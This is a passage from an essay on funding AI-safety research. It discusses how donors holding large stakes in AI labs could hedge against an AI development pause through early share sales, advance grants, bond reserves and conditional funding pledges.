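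This reply is strongest if the halt is long and secure. It is weaker if the halt might collapse after a few years, because the research would have to be done before then. Money might also buy little in a fast race, when labs are already spending heavily on safety and there is no time to train researchers. During a pause, the same money could hire experienced staff and buy cheap chips, and there could be enough time to use both.

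Roth Tran concluded that foundations should judge mission hedging case by case, calling it "a specific strategy for specific foundations" (American Economic Association, 2019). A donor to AI safety should also consider what other donors own. The founders, employees and foundations connected to Anthropic and OpenAI hold about $520 billion of the two companies' shares for charity. Donors as a group would already have ample money in a race but would be short of it in a pause, so the next billion dollars would be more useful in bonds.

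Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that a wider range of funders would make the field more resilient. Recruiting new donors would protect the field if one donor changed their mind, but it would offer little protection against a crash if the new donors all held Anthropic stock.

### Selling early

The hypothetical donor with 70% of its assets in AI shares could cut that to 20% by selling $5 billion of them. If AI shares then fell by 80%, the donor would have $4 billion more than if it hadn't sold. If they doubled instead, it would have $5 billion less.

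If those were the only two possibilities, selling would leave the donor with more money on average only if the chance of a fall were above 56%. If a dollar did twice as much good after the fall, selling would do more good on average if that chance were above 38%. Most donors also do more good with their first billion dollars than with their tenth, which lowers the threshold further. These figures exclude interest on the proceeds and tax, which is low for American private foundations.

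Donors who cannot judge these odds could sell in stages. Anyone who had sold all their Anthropic shares at the November low would have missed a huge gain. Donors who sell on a fixed schedule also don't have to guess when investors will begin to expect a pause, though lock-ups limit how early most Anthropic insiders can start selling.

### Paying grants in advance

If a foundation pays a multi-year grant in full at the start, the research group can protect the money from a later crash by keeping it in cash or short-term bonds.

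The drawback is that the foundation can no longer stop paying a group that does bad work. It could instead put the money in a separate trust that releases each year's payment when the group meets agreed conditions, such as hiring enough experienced researchers. The trust, too, would have to hold safe assets. Such a trust would suit Resolution's conditional $52 million, for example.

Advance payment works best for groups that already exist. It doesn't help lab teams that might need a new employer during a pause, because nobody knows yet which teams those will be.

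### Keeping a reserve

A reserve could pay for those teams. A funder would need about $2.9 billion in government bonds to spend $1 billion at the start of a pause and another $1 billion after each of the next two years, assuming the two-year yield of 4.8% that Xinhua reported on December 4. That $2.9 billion is 13% to 18% of what Good Ventures probably owns.

Until a pause came, the reserve would earn almost $140 million a year in interest, which the funder could give away. The main cost would be missing any further rise in AI shares. Short-term bonds are safer than long-term ones for this purpose, because a rise in interest rates lowers the price of long-term bonds much more.

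The funder would also need people ready to spend the reserve. Coefficient could ask a few temporary grantmakers to assess the labs' safety teams now and keep the assessments up to date. Many lab researchers would probably talk to them if the conversations stayed confidential.

### Promising money if a pause happens

A funder could publicly promise to give, for example, $500 million a year for three years if the US government bans training runs above a stated size. Researchers could then plan to stay in the field, and governments would know that a pause would not have to interrupt alignment research.

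The conditions for releasing the promised money would need careful wording. A six-week delay at one lab should not release it, but a ban with a few exemptions probably should. The promise should also be for a fixed dollar amount backed by a reserve, rather than for something like 1% of somebody's Anthropic shares, because a pause would lower the shares' value just when the money was due.

The biggest risk is that labs would cut their safety teams sooner, knowing somebody else would pay. Other donors might also hold back, as some did when Open Philanthropy announced its plans for GiveWell. A funder could reduce the first risk by paying a lab's former researchers only if the lab gave them chips and access to its models. But if the lab refused, the researchers would go unfunded because of a decision they didn't make, so the funder would need to set aside some money without that condition.

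Governments could make the same kind of promise with much more money. Congress could approve funds that agencies could spend only if a halt took effect, and the agencies could choose research teams and draft contracts beforehand. In the halt scenario, this could bring forward some of the public money that would otherwise arrive in the third year, when Good Ventures would be close to running out.
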